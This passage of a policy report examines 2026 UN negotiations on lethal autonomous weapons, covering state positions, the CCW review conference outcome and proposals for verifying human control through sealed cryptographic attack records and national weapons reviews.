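The wording on human control is also uncertain. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On 1 September, Human Rights Watch strongly recommended attaching "human" to both nouns (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). Three days later, Türkiye's delegate spoke of "control and human judgment", and the chair seems to have used the same phrase when he presented the adopted report. In that order, "human" may describe only the judgement, and a state could argue that software may supply the control. Both transcripts are machine-made, so a lawyer should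 check the word order in the final report before relying on this point.

### The case for a treaty with two parts

Most supporters of a treaty want it to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Stop Killer Robots would prohibit those that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The ICRC would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that are unpredictable, and would apply its practical limits to the rest.

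In August the ICRC called the July draft a good enough basis for negotiations but thought it lacked a ban on attacking people. It proposed prohibiting any lethal autonomous weapon designed or used in a way that lets a person's presence, proximity or contact trigger it, and any whose target profile represents people. The first part of this proposal closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines.

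The ICRC gave three reasons. It found it hard to picture realistic fighting in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warned that police forces might acquire the weapons, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort, and that armed groups might obtain or modify them. The UN human rights office gave a similar warning about armed groups and criminals before the November conference.

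Under the ICRC's wording, a munition could still attack a tank with four people inside, because its target profile represents the tank. Someone who objects on grounds of dignity to machines killing people would find this odd, since the crew die without any person having considered them. But the ICRC's argument depends mainly on the risk of hitting the wrong target, and a tank is much easier to recognise than a human fighter. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) also supports a ban on targeting people, but stresses that it would not address every serious concern about autonomous weapons.

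Human Rights Watch also wants a ban on targeting people, but in September it asked states to adopt the existing text first and leave improvements to later negotiations. This was sensible in a forum where any government could block the report, but it meant that campaigners were defending a text without the prohibition they cared about most.

### Why some governments resist binding rules

The United States, Russia, Israel and Türkiye all resist a binding treaty, but they don't give identical reasons.

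In 2021 the American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text, which it thought would clarify what international law requires and encourage responsible behaviour. A government can accept detailed guidance in a non-binding text without fearing that a court will apply it. But the government can also ignore that guidance in a war, when it matters.

Russia told the preparatory committee in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It holds that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that the weapons can reduce the harm of war. It accepts the need for human control but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. If every state did so, a requirement of human control would rule out very little. The blinding-laser protocol is a fair answer to Russia's objection to new restrictions, since IHL already applied to lasers before 1995 and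 states still found it useful to agree on a specific ban.

Israel argued in earlier sessions of the Geneva talks that existing law is adequate and that states should not give up the military and humanitarian advantages these weapons may bring. It depends heavily on automatic defences against rockets, so a badly drafted definition could harm it more than most states.

Türkiye's objections are the most detailed. Its delegate joined the September consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal duties. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and it reads "must" in the text as binding each state only to obligations it has already accepted. It doesn't take human control to mean constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, and it said weapons could still navigate and protect themselves within limits a person had approved. It also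 opposes using the group's work as a step towards a treaty.

The delegate added that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research and industry or require states to share source code or training data. Türkiye has a commercial interest in this because it makes the Kargu-2, the munition at the centre of the dispute over Libya. But the wish to protect industry isn't limited to opponents of a treaty, since all the CCW's members support the 2019 principle on peaceful uses.

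The United Kingdom and China welcomed the September report without calling for treaty negotiations. The UK wanted later work to draw on legal, military and technical experts, and China wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone.

### The November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ran in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. Before it opened, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The proposal failed, although around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

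Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed that the expert group would "develop" an instrument, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The group has two years to do so. It may recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts can now write a complete text, including individual prohibitions, but no government has promised to be bound by it.

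Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to finish a treaty by the end of 2026, but in den Bosch had already said in March that they would realistically miss that deadline, ThePrint reported. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. The UN's and the campaign's descriptions are both fair, because states have agreed for the first time in twelve years of talks to write an instrument, but those with some of the most advanced weapons have kept the power to make it voluntary.

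Support for a treaty looks much greater outside the CCW. In October 2026, 163 states, about 84 per cent of the UN's 193 members, backed a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. However, the committee decides by majority and its resolutions aren't binding, so a vote in favour commits a government to little. Fewer states have committed themselves in the CCW, which would do the negotiating. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text.

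The 163 states could negotiate a treaty without the others. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines left the CCW in the 1990s after it failed to agree on a ban, and completed their own treaty in 1997. Stop Killer Robots suggested a similar route after the 2021 conference, according to Stern. The mine treaty changed the behaviour of many armies, and even some governments that never joined used fewer mines. But the United States, Russia and Israel stayed out, and several European members have recently withdrawn because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main producers could set a standard for everyone else, but it would leave many of the most capable weapons unregulated.

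### A difference that inspectors can't see

Whatever the instrument's legal status, people will ask how to tell whether a state obeys it. Inspectors can count missile silos and analyse samples from a chemical plant, but the only difference between a drone that waits for a person's approval and one that attacks by itself may be a software setting.

Inspectors could confirm that a drone's software requires human approval before every attack, but its owner could install another version the next day. Türkiye's statement on source code suggests that states would rarely let inspectors read the code. Even with access, inspectors would have to establish that the weapons run the program they have read, and a trained neural network is hard to understand from its stored numbers.

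Watching an attack also wouldn't reveal whether a person chose the target. Even if an observer picked up a radio signal between the drone and its base, the signal would show only that a link existed, not what it was used for.

Outsiders could sometimes detect a violation by comparing the number of attacks with the number of human operators. For example, if an army has 50 operators and each needs three minutes to choose a target and order an attack, they can order at most 1,000 attacks an hour. If the army carries out 2,000 separate drone attacks in one hour, at least half of them got less than three minutes of an operator's attention. This method could expose an enormous violation, but it would not reveal a few hundred autonomous attacks among thousands that people ordered. The army could also claim to have more operators than anyone knew about.

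The CCW gives its members little help with verification. None of its protocols creates a body of inspectors, and the blinding-laser protocol has no procedure for checking compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, but its inspectors have factories and stockpiles to examine in peacetime, whereas an autonomous mode may exist only as a file until the day of the attack.

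### Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed that states keep evidence of the human decision behind each attack and seal that evidence so that any later alteration could be detected. They didn't try to prove that a weapon could never act alone.

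The seal relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single pixel of a video changes its code completely. No one can feasibly recover the video from its code or make a different video with the same code. A state can therefore hand over the code without revealing the video.

For one attack by a remotely controlled drone, the procedure would work roughly as follows:

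1. The control station records what the operator sees, who the operator is, which target the operator chooses, and the time of each command.
2. When the attack ends, a computer calculates the code for the whole record.
3. The state sends the code to an international organisation, which notes when it arrived. The state keeps the record itself.
4. Months later, the organisation asks to see the record, either because somebody has complained about the attack or because it has picked the attack at random.
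5. The state produces the record, and the organisation calculates the code again. If the two codes match, nobody has changed the record since the state sent the first one.
6. Inspectors examine the record to see whether a person chose the target.

Storage would not be a serious obstacle. A minute of video at five megabits per second takes up about 37.5 megabytes, so one-minute videos of 10,000 attacks would fit on a single 500-gigabyte disk.

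The organisation could detect violations by opening a random sample of the records. Suppose that nobody really chose the target in 1 per cent of recorded attacks, and that an inspector who opened one of these records would notice. The organisation would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one violation if it opened 100 records at random, and about a 95 per cent chance if it opened 300. The same calculation gives the chance that at least one soldier refuses an unlawful order.

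A very short record would be easier to crack. If it held only the time of the attack to the second and one of 1,000 map squares, a given day would have 86.4 million possible records. An ordinary computer could calculate the code for all of them within minutes and see which one matched. The state can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before calculating the code.

Altmann returned to the problem with the political scientist Frank Sauer in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They recognised that counting weapons, the usual method of older arms control treaties, can't reveal how autonomous the weapons are, and they again looked to records that could show afterwards whether a person had been in control. The expert group's July draft moved slightly in this direction, because a weapon can hardly be "traceable" unless somebody keeps a record of what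 it did. But the draft leaves those records with the state that made them.

### What sealed records would miss

A matching code proves that a record hasn't changed since the organisation received the code, but not that the record was true to begin with. An army could write a program that approves targets in an operator's name, and the record of the false approval would still match its code. Requiring the army to send the code within a minute or two would leave less time for forgery, but it wouldn't stop a program that creates the false approval during the attack.

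The records would still help inspectors identify officers who approve whatever the software proposes. They would show how long officers take to decide and how often they reject a proposal, figures that armies seldom publish.

An army could also attack without keeping a record. The organisation would learn of the omission only if it had other evidence of the attack, such as wreckage, satellite pictures or witnesses, and could link that evidence to the army. Giving each weapon a serial number and requiring its owner to account for it would make omissions easier to detect, but small drones are cheap and armies lose thousands of them for ordinary reasons.

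Terminal guidance leaves a gap in the record. If a drone loses its link 500 metres from the truck its pilot chose, the control station can record the choice but not what the drone does next. If the drone then switched to a different truck, the record would still show a careful human decision. A recorder on the drone could fill the gap only if it survived the explosion and somebody recovered it.

Secrecy is probably the greatest political obstacle. The record of an attack shows how good an army's cameras are and what its intelligence officers knew. Even unopened codes would reveal how many attacks the army made each hour. A state could hide that number by sending one combined code for the whole day, but it would then have until midnight to forge records. It could also calculate a separate code for each part of a record. Inspectors could then open the operator's commands and the times without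 seeing the video, but they couldn't judge whether the operator had looked at the right object.

These objections would be strongest during a war, when a government is least willing to help an international organisation. In peacetime there would be few attacks to record. The sealed records are therefore better suited to investigating an attack afterwards than to warning other states that an army is preparing to fight autonomously. They would be most useful to a government that has obeyed the rule and wants to prove it, because it could open a record and show that the record had not been altered since the day of the attack.

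### National weapons reviews

States already have a way to check their own weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, after which the campaign group is named, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party to the protocol but also reviews its weapons.

A national reviewer, unlike an international inspector, has access to the source code, the test results and the engineers before anybody uses the weapon. The reviewer can repeat tests, plant false targets and cut the radio link. The expert group's drafts would require a new review when a change affects how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Ordinary weapons are modified only occasionally, but a drone's software may change every week. On 3 September the chair replaced "substantially" with "material"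 throughout the text because he thought the old term too ambiguous. A reviewer could not tell from either word whether 500 new training pictures would require another review.

During the same session, Mexico argued that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). Such tests would make a review much more useful, because a classifier that performs well on a clear day at a test range may fail in smoke or when an enemy has covered its lorries with wooden panels.

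The weakness of national reviews is that each state judges its own weapons. The protocol doesn't require a state to publish its conclusions, or even to confirm that it carried out a review. The December draft encouraged governments to exchange their practices but let them withhold anything they considered a matter of national security or commercial secrecy. Türkiye said it would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. A rival therefore has little reason to believe a government that says its weapons have passed.

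A review also applies only existing law. Unless states agree on a new prohibition, a reviewer can reject a munition that chooses its own targets only if its use would break a rule such as distinction. States can therefore use reviews to apply a treaty on autonomous weapons, but not as a substitute for one.

The same kind of code that seals an attack record could strengthen a review. After approving a version of the software, the reviewer could calculate its code and give that code to the units that use the weapon. Before each launch, a technician could use the code to check that the drone was running the approved version. This would let an army detect unauthorised changes by its own soldiers or contractors. It wouldn't reassure another country, because the army would still control the reviewer, the technician and the drone.
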